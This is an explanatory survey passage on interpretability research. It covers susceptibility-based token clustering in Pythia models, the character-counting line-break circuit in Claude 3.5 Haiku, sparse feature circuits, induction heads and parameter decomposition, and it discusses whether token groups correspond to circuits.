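A loss effect describes one training step from one set of weights. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how each component of the model would change if a token had slightly more weight in the training loss and the model settled again. The paper calls these responses *susceptibilities*, after the physical quantity that measures how strongly a material magnetizes in a magnetic field. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used susceptibilities to group 780,000 tokens by the responses of Pythia-14M, a smaller model added later to the Pythia suite.

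### From extra weight to a covariance

Suppose token $i$ gets extra weight $h$, so the loss changes from the mean loss $L$ to $L_h = (1-h)L + h\,\ell_i$. Many weight settings near the trained weights $w^*$ do almost equally well, so the method uses a probability distribution over settings:

$$p_h(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-n\beta\, L_h(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

Here $n\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours a low loss, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it keeps the weights near $w^*$.

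For each component $C$, such as an attention head, let $\phi_C(w) = L(w)-L(w^*)$, with all the weights outside $C$ fixed at their trained values. This is how much the mean loss rises when only that component changes. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ changes with $h$, divided by $n\beta$. Differentiating the exponential at $h=0$ gives

$$\chi_i^C = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_i(w)-L(w)\big].$$

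One can therefore sample model weights from the original distribution and measure how the component's $\phi_C$ and the token's loss vary together, without reweighting any tokens.

For example, suppose three samples of a head's weights raise the mean loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 nats. They raise the loss on the second "Lovelace" by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 nats, and lower the loss on "signed" by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 nats. The susceptibility is −0.020 for "Lovelace" and +0.013 for "signed", because changes that damage the head worsen the prediction of "Lovelace" more than average and improve the prediction of "signed". Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over tokens, then interpret a negative value as a sign that the head promotes the token and a positive value as a sign that the head suppresses it.

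The samples come from *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which adds noise to gradient descent:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\big[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_k)+\gamma(w_k-w^*)\big]+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_k ,$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on a small batch, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\xi_k$ is random noise. For Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues used a version that also rescales the step for each weight, much as Adam does. They ran four chains with 100 draws each and 55 steps between draws.

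### A neighbourhood instead of a single step

*The Loss Kernel* (2025) most clearly connects this kind of sampling to the effect matrix. It measures the covariance between the losses on two examples over nearby weights. If the noise in the weights is small and has the same variance $s^2$ in every direction, the covariance for tokens $i$ and $j$ is approximately $s^2\,g_i\cdot g_j$, which is the effect matrix entry with the opposite sign and a different scale.

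SGLD's noise varies by direction because the loss restricts movement in steep directions. If the mean loss is quadratic with Hessian $H$ and minimum $w^*$, the covariance becomes $g_i^\top(n\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_j$, which has the form of an influence function. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates such covariances from several SGLD chains, which avoids the curvature approximation that Grosse and colleagues needed.

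Susceptibilities are less closely tied to gradients. At an exact minimum, the mean loss has no slope, so $\phi_C$ depends on the square of a small movement and the token's gradient averages out of the covariance. With a single weight, noise variance $s^2$, and curvatures $a$ for the mean loss and $c$ for the token's loss,

$$\chi = -\tfrac12\, s^4\, a\,(c-a).$$

The susceptibility then depends on how sharply the token's loss curves compared with the mean. In the colon example, QDG would tend to separate "the" from the line break, but this idealized susceptibility might not, because both outcomes have the same curvature with respect to the logits. But real checkpoints are not at an exact minimum, and samples can move far enough for higher-order effects to matter. In Pythia-14M, newlines and capitalized words that follow a full stop fall into different clusters.

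Averaging over nearby parameter values can reveal dependence on a component that a single update doesn't disturb, and can capture curvature that a linear estimate leaves out. But it doesn't show which tokens in a batch changed a loss, or whether an update helped or harmed a prediction. It describes how the distribution over parameters would shift if it reached equilibrium again after the reweighting, which may differ from what an optimizer does next. Finding when a response developed requires repeating the sampling at many checkpoints, as *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) did for a model with 3 million parameters.

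The sampling also takes far more computation than measuring token losses before and after an update. At the settings above, sampling each component of Pythia-14M takes about 22,000 noisy gradient steps, or about 700,000 for all 32 components. Gordon and colleagues used 16 GPUs for up to five days. Baker and colleagues put the cost per checkpoint at about $2,000 for the model with 410 million parameters and about $5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion.

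### Separating types of attention head

Baker and colleagues first tested the method on the 3-million-parameter model, a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. Earlier experiments that removed heads had identified the circuit for copying by induction, which consists of two induction heads in the second layer and three supporting heads in the first. The other six heads in the second layer, called *multigram heads*, mainly help predict common sequences of tokens, including some with gaps.

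The researchers made a table for each layer, with a row for each token and a column for each head. They used principal component analysis to find the patterns that explain the most variation in each table. The first pattern was nearly the same for every head and explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second pattern had one sign for every head in the induction circuit and the opposite sign for every other head. It mainly contrasted tokens in copied sequences with tokens that end words. The signs imply that the induction circuit promotes copied tokens and that the multigram heads suppress them.

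The second pattern had to contain both signs because it is perpendicular to a nearly uniform first pattern. But nothing forced the split to fall exactly between the known groups of heads, and the same split appeared in three more models trained from different random seeds. This is good evidence that susceptibilities contain information about mechanisms. However, the researchers knew the heads' roles beforehand, and the pattern explained only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second.

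The covariance estimate may partly explain why the first pattern is so dominant. It uses samples in which only one head varies, together with an average of $\ell_i-L$ over samples in which all the weights vary. That average is the same for every head, so it can make their susceptibilities look more alike.

Baker and colleagues compared each token's susceptibility for a head with the change in the token's loss when they removed that head. The two measures had almost no correlation for the two heads and two datasets they plotted. The researchers conclude that susceptibilities add new information, but the result could also mean that susceptibilities are a poor guide to what a head contributes to a prediction. A fairer comparison would first remove the pattern shared by all the heads, which makes up nearly all the variation.

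*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) tested the second pattern by retraining the model. Giving more weight to the tokens that this pattern associates with the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. This supports the link between those tokens and the circuit. But many of the tokens are examples of copying, so a simple rule that selects repeated text might have had a similar effect.

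### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

For Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile and described each token by its 32 susceptibilities. They put the components on the same scale, then subtracted each token's average over components to remove the shared pattern. They linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens.

Their algorithm looks for groups with low *conductance*, which is the share of a group's total link strength that leads outside the group. If the links of a group's members have a total strength of 1,000, and 150 of that leads outside, the conductance is 0.15. The search works as follows:

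1. Pick a token at random and follow a random walk along the links, returning to the starting token with a probability of 0.1% at each step.
2. Rank the tokens the walk reaches by how often it visits them, and find the cut-off in this ranking that gives the lowest conductance.
3. If the group contains more than 99% of the tokens reached, treat it as part of the dense centre of the data and set those tokens aside. If it has fewer than 20 tokens, discard the starting token.
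4. Otherwise, record the group as a cluster. Repeat until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

The search found 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each. If no token is counted twice, about 64% of the sample belongs to a cluster. Like the clustering in POLCA, the algorithm can leave tokens unclustered, and its thresholds affect how many clusters it finds.

Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics are in different clusters, as are opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters combine different tokens with a similar role, such as variable names after a multiplication sign, the words "thus", "therefore" and "hence", or months and seasons. One cluster contains newlines in legal text with a limited line length, much like the newline cluster that QDG found in Pythia-70M.

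Most clusters still contain few different answers. Their average entropy, a measure of variety, is 1.23, equivalent to about two equally common tokens if the unit is bits, or three if it is nats. Many clusters are also specific to one source, such as the comma after "ECT" in lists of Enron email addresses. The sample gives all 13 sources equal weight, so cluster sizes don't show how often the model needs each pattern and can't be used to test the power law in the quanta hypothesis.

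The researchers labelled the clusters with the help of a language model and checked 30 tokens from each of twelve clusters. More than 90% of the tokens fitted the cluster's theme in seven of the twelve, and fewer than 75% did in only one. The researchers chose some of the twelve to illustrate particular kinds of pattern, so the figures may not be typical of all the clusters.

To explain why clusters form, Gordon and colleagues write a token's susceptibilities as a sum over patterns in the data:

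$$\chi_i = \sum_m s_m(i)\,\chi_m-\bar\chi .$$

Here $s_m(i)$ is how strongly pattern $m$ accounts for the token following its context, $\chi_m$ is the model's response to that pattern, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. A polygenic token's susceptibilities would combine the responses to several patterns, but the algorithm is meant to put the token in at most one cluster. The token's 32 susceptibilities can't determine a unique mixture of hundreds of patterns without further assumptions, such as that only a few patterns apply to each token.

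### Comparison with sparse-autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. No trained autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used existing autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, for three layers of Pythia-70M.

They took up to 30 tokens from each cluster and ran the model on the text around each one. A feature counted as active on a token if its activation was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth for that stretch of text. A cluster had a match if one of its top-ranked features was active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens. This was true of 259 clusters (51%). Nearly all the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so the matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

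But a match doesn't show that the feature and the cluster capture the same skill. The researchers measured each feature at the position where the model has already read the token, whereas a susceptibility concerns predicting that token from earlier text. A feature that only recognizes "the" could therefore match any cluster of "the". In the published list, one feature matches three clusters of "the" that differ in the preceding text. Another matches three clusters with no obvious link: a journal code, the end of a mathematics question and the digits "00" in article identifiers.

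The other half may have no match for several reasons. A cluster may correspond to a combination of features, none of which is active on 80% of the cluster's tokens. The relevant feature may be in another layer, may be active before the token appears, or may not exist in Pythia-70M. Some clusters may also be mixtures that don't reflect a single mechanism. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show how much the clusters miss, since the matches cover at most 259 of the 98,304 features.

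### Sensitivity to sampling and model size

Baker and colleagues name the quality of the sampling as the method's main limitation. The sampling settings affect the results in ways that are poorly understood, and successive samples are correlated. Baker and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 30 for the 3-million-parameter model, while Gordon and colleagues used 3 for the smaller Pythia models and 10 for the two largest.

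As a check, Gordon and colleagues set $n\beta$ to zero, which leaves only random noise around the trained weights. They still found 288 clusters, but these were smaller and less varied, and they no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The shape of the loss therefore adds information, although noise alone reveals some groups.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a more serious problem in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull towards the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only that pull and not the loss. The paper studies a different quantity, but susceptibilities depend on the same kind of sampling. If the samples behave differently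 from the trained model, their covariances may describe how predictions break down under heavy damage instead of how the model normally makes them.

Tokens that formed a cluster in Pythia-14M also tended to be close together in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But clustering the larger models directly produced only 241 to 358 groups, even though the quanta hypothesis implies that larger models have learned more skills. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, and that larger models respond to more patterns, which may blur the groups. The number of clusters therefore can't be used to count a model's skills.

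## From groups of tokens to circuits

About half of the susceptibility clusters matched a feature, and Minniti and colleagues built a working model from their groups, but neither result identified the circuits that the original networks use. Researchers have both a cluster and a detailed circuit for one behaviour, predicting newlines in text with a limited line length. QDG found the cluster in Pythia-70M. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traced the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model.

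### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Suppose a document limits its lines to 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more, including the space before it, so it doesn't fit and the correct next token is a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits. The model's input is a number for each token, without character counts, and the model has to infer the limit from earlier lines.

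Gurnee and colleagues started with the crosscoder features active on this example. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. To study each step on more text, they also rewrapped ordinary prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters.

The model first estimates how many characters the current line contains, mostly with attention heads in its first two layers. Near the start of a line, each head attends to the newline that began it. The head's attention then spreads to recent tokens instead, after a number of tokens that differs between heads. The attention pattern therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. Each head's output corresponds to this token count times the average token length, about four characters, with a correction if recent tokens are unusually long or short. Together, five heads in the first layer explain 93%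 of the variation in the true character count, and eleven heads across both layers explain 97%.

The model represents the count as a position along a curve, which Gurnee and colleagues call a *feature manifold*. When they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Ten crosscoder features cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges are wider at higher counts.

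A curve helps the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head scores earlier tokens by taking inner products. If the count $c$ and the width $k$ were single numbers, their product would grow with both and would not peak when the two were nearly equal. Suppose instead that each count is a point on a circle, two degrees further round for each character. A head that rotates the current count by ten degrees before comparing it with the width gets the score

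$$\cos\big(2^\circ\,(k-c-5)\big),$$

which is largest when five characters remain. This peak is very broad, since the score is still 0.985 when ten characters remain. A curve that bends through more dimensions can separate nearby counts better.

Haiku has several *boundary heads* that work in a similar way. Each newline token carries a representation of the length of the line it ends. In the model's ordinary activations, the directions for a character count and for an equal line width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After a boundary head transforms them, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The heads respond most strongly at different distances from the line width. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes them.

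Finally, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the word it is about to predict. Late in the network, it represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text, a random line break scored higher than a random position without one 91% of the time.

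Interventions support this account. Removing the main dimensions of the count from an early layer had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a newline. In the aluminum example, replacing the count with the average representation of a different count changed whether the model predicted a newline, even when the researchers altered only the six dimensions of the curve. Similar interventions also worked on the two dimensions that represent the remaining space.

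The researchers also used the mechanism to make the model fail. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks a point in records of code changes where it can make sense to start counting. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example drew some of their attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction, although the line length stayed the same. Most of the 180 two-character sequences had only a moderate effect, and the few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols.

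Gurnee and colleagues didn't study how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one limit, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

### Comparing the cluster with the circuit

Michaud and colleagues used QDG to find line breaking without looking for it specifically, and Haiku, at least, has specialized machinery for this behaviour. Grouping tokens by their correct answers alone would probably have mixed these newlines with those that end paragraphs or list items.

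But a list of newlines doesn't reveal the intermediate quantities the model computes. Even with the behaviour already chosen, Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first tried to find the mechanism without features, by training probes and altering activations. They didn't know that they needed to distinguish the current count from the line width, or that the model represents the width only at newlines.

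The cluster and the circuit also cover different tokens. Haiku has features that lower the probability of a newline when the next word barely fits, so the line-breaking circuit can also help predict ordinary words. QDG would tend to put those words in other clusters because the correct next token is not a newline.

The newline in the aluminum example also depends on another skill, knowing which element has atomic number 13, so it is a polygenic token. Haiku gave it a probability of 0.79, a loss of 0.24 nats, so QDG's threshold of 0.1 nats would have excluded it. QDG's newlines are probably easier cases, in which almost any likely next word would be too long.

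Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can break lines if they have enough context. But Pythia-70M has only six layers and may use a cruder method than Haiku, such as counting tokens instead of characters. Finding a circuit in Haiku therefore can't confirm that the tokens in the Pythia cluster share a mechanism.

### Passing clusters to circuit discovery

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, avoid this problem by finding clusters and circuits in the same model, Pythia-70M. Michaud was a co-author, and the first stage of their pipeline is a variant of QDG. They kept tokens with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3 nats and dropped any that completed a pair of tokens already present in the text. This rule is stricter than QDG's and would remove the second "Lovelace". To cluster 100,000 tokens instead of 10,000, they compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a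 random projection and applied k-means directly to the compressed gradients. They also tried clustering tokens by their activations and by how much each part of the model affected the prediction.

The next stage applies sparse autoencoders to every layer and also tracks the remainder that their features don't explain. For each token in a cluster, the pipeline estimates how much the loss would change if a feature's activation $f$ were zero:

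$$\Delta\ell \approx -f\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}.$$

Like a loss effect, this is a first-order estimate, but it estimates the effect of changing an activation instead of the weights. If $f$ is 2 and the derivative is −0.3, removing the feature raises the loss by about 0.6 nats. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that evaluates the derivative at ten points between zero and $f$. They summed each feature's effects over all positions in a text, averaged the totals over the cluster, and kept the features with the largest averages. They found the connections with a similar calculation for pairs of features.

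The pipeline produced thousands of circuits. Marks and colleagues labelled two in detail, and in both cases a cluster that seemed to represent one mechanism turned out to combine several.

One of these clusters involves continuing numbered sequences. Its circuit includes general features that increment many different numbers and letters. It also includes narrow induction features, such as one that copies the "3" from an earlier "A3" when "A" appears again. Together, the two kinds of features help the model predict "4".

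The other cluster contains "to" before a verb. Some features respond to words that "to" can follow directly, such as "excited" in "They were excited to". A separate set responds to objects, such as "us" in "They asked us to". Both sets affect the output of the last layer, but they remain partly separate.

Averaging over a cluster can hide this kind of division. Suppose 60% of the tokens rely on one feature and 40% on another, and removing the relevant feature raises a token's loss by 0.5 nats. The average effects over the cluster are then 0.3 and 0.2 nats. A cut-off of 0.25, which Marks and colleagues used for "to", would keep only the first feature, while a cut-off of 0.15 would keep both, even though no token uses both.

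The strongest tests in *Sparse Feature Circuits* used behaviours that the researchers had chosen themselves. For subject–verb agreement, they measured a circuit's *faithfulness*,

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's performance, $m(C)$ is its performance when everything outside the circuit has its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its performance when everything does. On new sentences, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance. Circuits made of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half.

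These results have limits. The test left out the first two layers, where features often respond to particular words. Some nodes were the parts of the activations that the features didn't explain, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. One circuit, which the researchers kept to 86 nodes so that they could label it by hand, had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

In a more practical test, Marks and colleagues examined a classifier that had learned to use gender to predict people's professions. They removed 55 features they judged irrelevant to the task. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 62% to 88.5% on data where gender and profession were unrelated. Feature circuits can therefore be useful even when they are incomplete.

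Marks and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness for the circuits from the automatic clusters, and they describe evaluating these clusters and circuits as an important open problem. The circuits can suggest that a cluster needs splitting, but they don't yet show that the resulting groups match the model's mechanisms.

### Induction heads and the timing of loss drops

Induction heads give better evidence that the loss on certain tokens falls because a circuit forms. At many points in training, Olsson and colleagues measured how strongly each attention head attended to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. They also compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th, to see how much the model gained from a longer context. In models with at least two layers, both measures changed abruptly in the same short period. One-layer models, which can't form the usual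 induction circuit, showed no such change.

The researchers then changed the architecture so that each position could also carry information about the token before it. This supplies the first half of the circuit, so an induction head can form in a single layer. The abrupt improvement now appeared in one-layer models too, and it came earlier in two-layer models. Other circuits could have formed at the same time as induction heads, but it is harder to explain why their timing would shift in the same way. The earlier experiment, which left copyable tokens out of the loss, supports the link between induction heads and the improvement in the other direction.

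### From the training signal to components

Researchers have also tried working from weight changes to components. In 2023, one group trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia articles with plain gradient descent and recorded how much each training passage changed each weight. The records for a small model took up about 880 gigabytes. The group kept only the 1,000 largest changes at each step, then looked for words that were unusually common in the passages that changed a particular neuron.

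One neuron's weights tended to change sharply when a passage contained "war". The researchers tested the neuron by setting its output to zero and comparing the model's most likely next word before and after. Among the 232 cases where "war" was the most likely next word either before or after, the prediction changed in 56%. Many of these predictions changed *to* "war", which suggests that the neuron normally suppressed the word in those contexts. The neuron's activations alone had not identified it.

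The method worked less well for other neurons. For a neuron linked to sports words, the prediction changed in only 14% of cases involving "season". Removing a neuron in an earlier layer affected 330 different words, and the method had identified only eight of them. Even the "war" neuron affected many unrelated words. Large weight changes can therefore point to a component that matters for a word, but they don't isolate a skill.

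The passages also don't show which predictions within them caused the change. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the gradient of the loss into three parts, relative to the model's activations at one position and layer. The *direct* part comes from using those activations to predict the next token. The *pre-cached* part comes from later predictions that use them through attention. The *shared* part is the rest of the gradient, which doesn't pass through those activations but can still affect them because the model uses the same weights at every position.

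To measure how each part builds a feature, they compare the feature's current strength with its strength in the finished model. If $w$ is the feature's direction and $r$ is the activation vector, the mismatch is

$$R=\tfrac12\big(w\cdot r_{\theta}-w\cdot r_{\theta^*}\big)^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the current set of weights and $\theta^*$ the final one. Part of a gradient has a positive influence if a small step of gradient descent along it reduces $R$. This calculation needs the final weights, so the researchers trained each model once and then repeated the run exactly. They added up the influences over the second run.

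They applied the method to a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares affect which moves are legal next and others don't, but the model represents both. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each part:

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-cached | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
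| Shared | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |

The direct influence was indistinguishable from zero for the squares that don't affect the next move. The model learned to represent those squares because of later moves and because of what it learned at other positions.

This matters for circuits with several steps. Rofin and colleagues trained small transformers on a task that needs a two-layer mechanism much like an induction head. When they blocked the pre-cached part of the gradient, the models couldn't learn the task. The first step of such a circuit has no immediate use, so the gradient that trains it has to come from the loss on later tokens. The same may be true of Haiku's representation of line width, since the length of the line just finished probably doesn't help much in predicting the first word of the next.

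In a small model trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes could still recover parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as before. The model therefore didn't need a signal from later predictions to learn most of the syntax tested.

Retraining a large model this way would take too much compute. For Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues instead removed features from the finished model and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features related to code and other formal text were more likely to have a very high or very low ratio between the two effects. This estimate applies only near the final checkpoint, so it doesn't show which predictions led the features to form during training.

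### Looking for quanta in the weights

*Parameter decomposition* skips the grouping of tokens and tries to divide the weights themselves into mechanisms. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues write a network's weights as a sum,

$$\theta^* = \sum_c P_c ,$$

where each component $P_c$ has an entry for every weight and can therefore span several layers. They train the components to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to reproduce the network's output on any given input with only a few of them active. To decide which components an input needs, they use the inner product of each component with the gradients of the network's outputs. This resembles the first term in POLCA, with learned components in place of Hessian directions and the outputs in place of the loss.

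*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) divides each weight matrix into pieces, each the outer product of two vectors. Small auxiliary networks predict which pieces are needed for each input. Training shrinks the other pieces by random amounts and penalizes any change in the output. This is a stricter test than removing all of them at once, because the output must stay the same under many partial removals.

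Both papers recovered known mechanisms in small artificial networks. A component that the network needs for some inputs but not others is close to what Michaud and colleagues mean by a quantum. But the decomposition is trained to use few components per input, so finding a sparse set doesn't show that the network learned its skills in discrete units. Decomposing a finished network also doesn't show when each component formed. Researchers could use the components as directions in POLCA, then check whether movement along each one happened in a short period and lowered the losses on the tokens that depend on it.

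### Why groups and circuits may not correspond

Similar gradients can come from different mechanisms if those mechanisms feed into the same later layers. Suppose two tokens have identical gradients in the late layers and perpendicular ones in the early layers, and each half of the network accounts for half of each gradient's squared length. The full gradients then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, although the early computations have nothing in common. This could be why QDG's variant put both uses of "to" in one cluster.

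Counting the units in a circuit is also difficult. A larger dictionary of features often divides one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Gurnee and colleagues found the character-count features in dictionaries of different sizes, but some split by line width. The ten features conveniently divide a continuous curve, and they don't imply ten separate skills. The researchers say that describing the curve as many separate pieces makes a simple computation look complicated, and they call this a "complexity tax".

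The counting mechanism may not fit a yes-or-no definition of a skill either. Eleven heads estimate the count somewhat better than five do. If the heads developed at different times, the model would have gradually become better at breaking lines, but we can't tell from the finished model whether this happened.

Skills can also share components. *On the creation of narrow AI* reports that a network's skills are often not confined to a set of neurons that researchers could keep while removing the rest. Similarly, some of Haiku's counting heads also respond to markers in code. Removing a whole head could therefore damage predictions unrelated to line length, even if the head is essential to the circuit. Adding a training penalty can push a skill into fewer components, but that changes the network and doesn't reveal how it was organized before.

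Researchers also have no agreed definition of a mechanism. In Pythia-70M, the circuits for making a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share more than 85% of their features. They could count as one mechanism with small variations or as two that overlap. Defining mechanisms by shared features might give a different answer from defining them by shared weights, and the quanta hypothesis doesn't specify which to use.

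### What a match would require

To show convincingly that a group of tokens matches a circuit, researchers would need to find both in the same model. For the newline cluster, they would have to trace the circuit for line breaking in Pythia-70M. If the two match, removing that circuit should raise the loss on new examples of the same kind of newline, but not on newlines that end paragraphs, where the correct token is the same for a different reason.

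Researchers also need to check whether the cluster includes all the tokens that the circuit helps predict. If removing the circuit raised the loss on 1,000 tokens and the cluster covered only the 400 newlines among them, the cluster would represent only part of what the circuit does. A method that allows a token to belong to several groups would do better, because the other 600 tokens might also depend on other skills.

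Checkpoints could show whether the circuit formed when the losses on those tokens fell. During that period, the effect matrix should show that training on some of the tokens lowered the loss on others, mainly through the circuit's weights. Leaving the tokens out of the loss should delay the circuit or prevent it from forming. A second training run should produce similar groups, even if different attention heads make up the circuit.

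Induction heads have already passed several of these tests, so they would be a good case for checking whether gradient clusters can recover a known circuit. But QDG and the pipeline of Marks and colleagues both try to remove copyable tokens before clustering, which excludes most of the tokens needed for this check.
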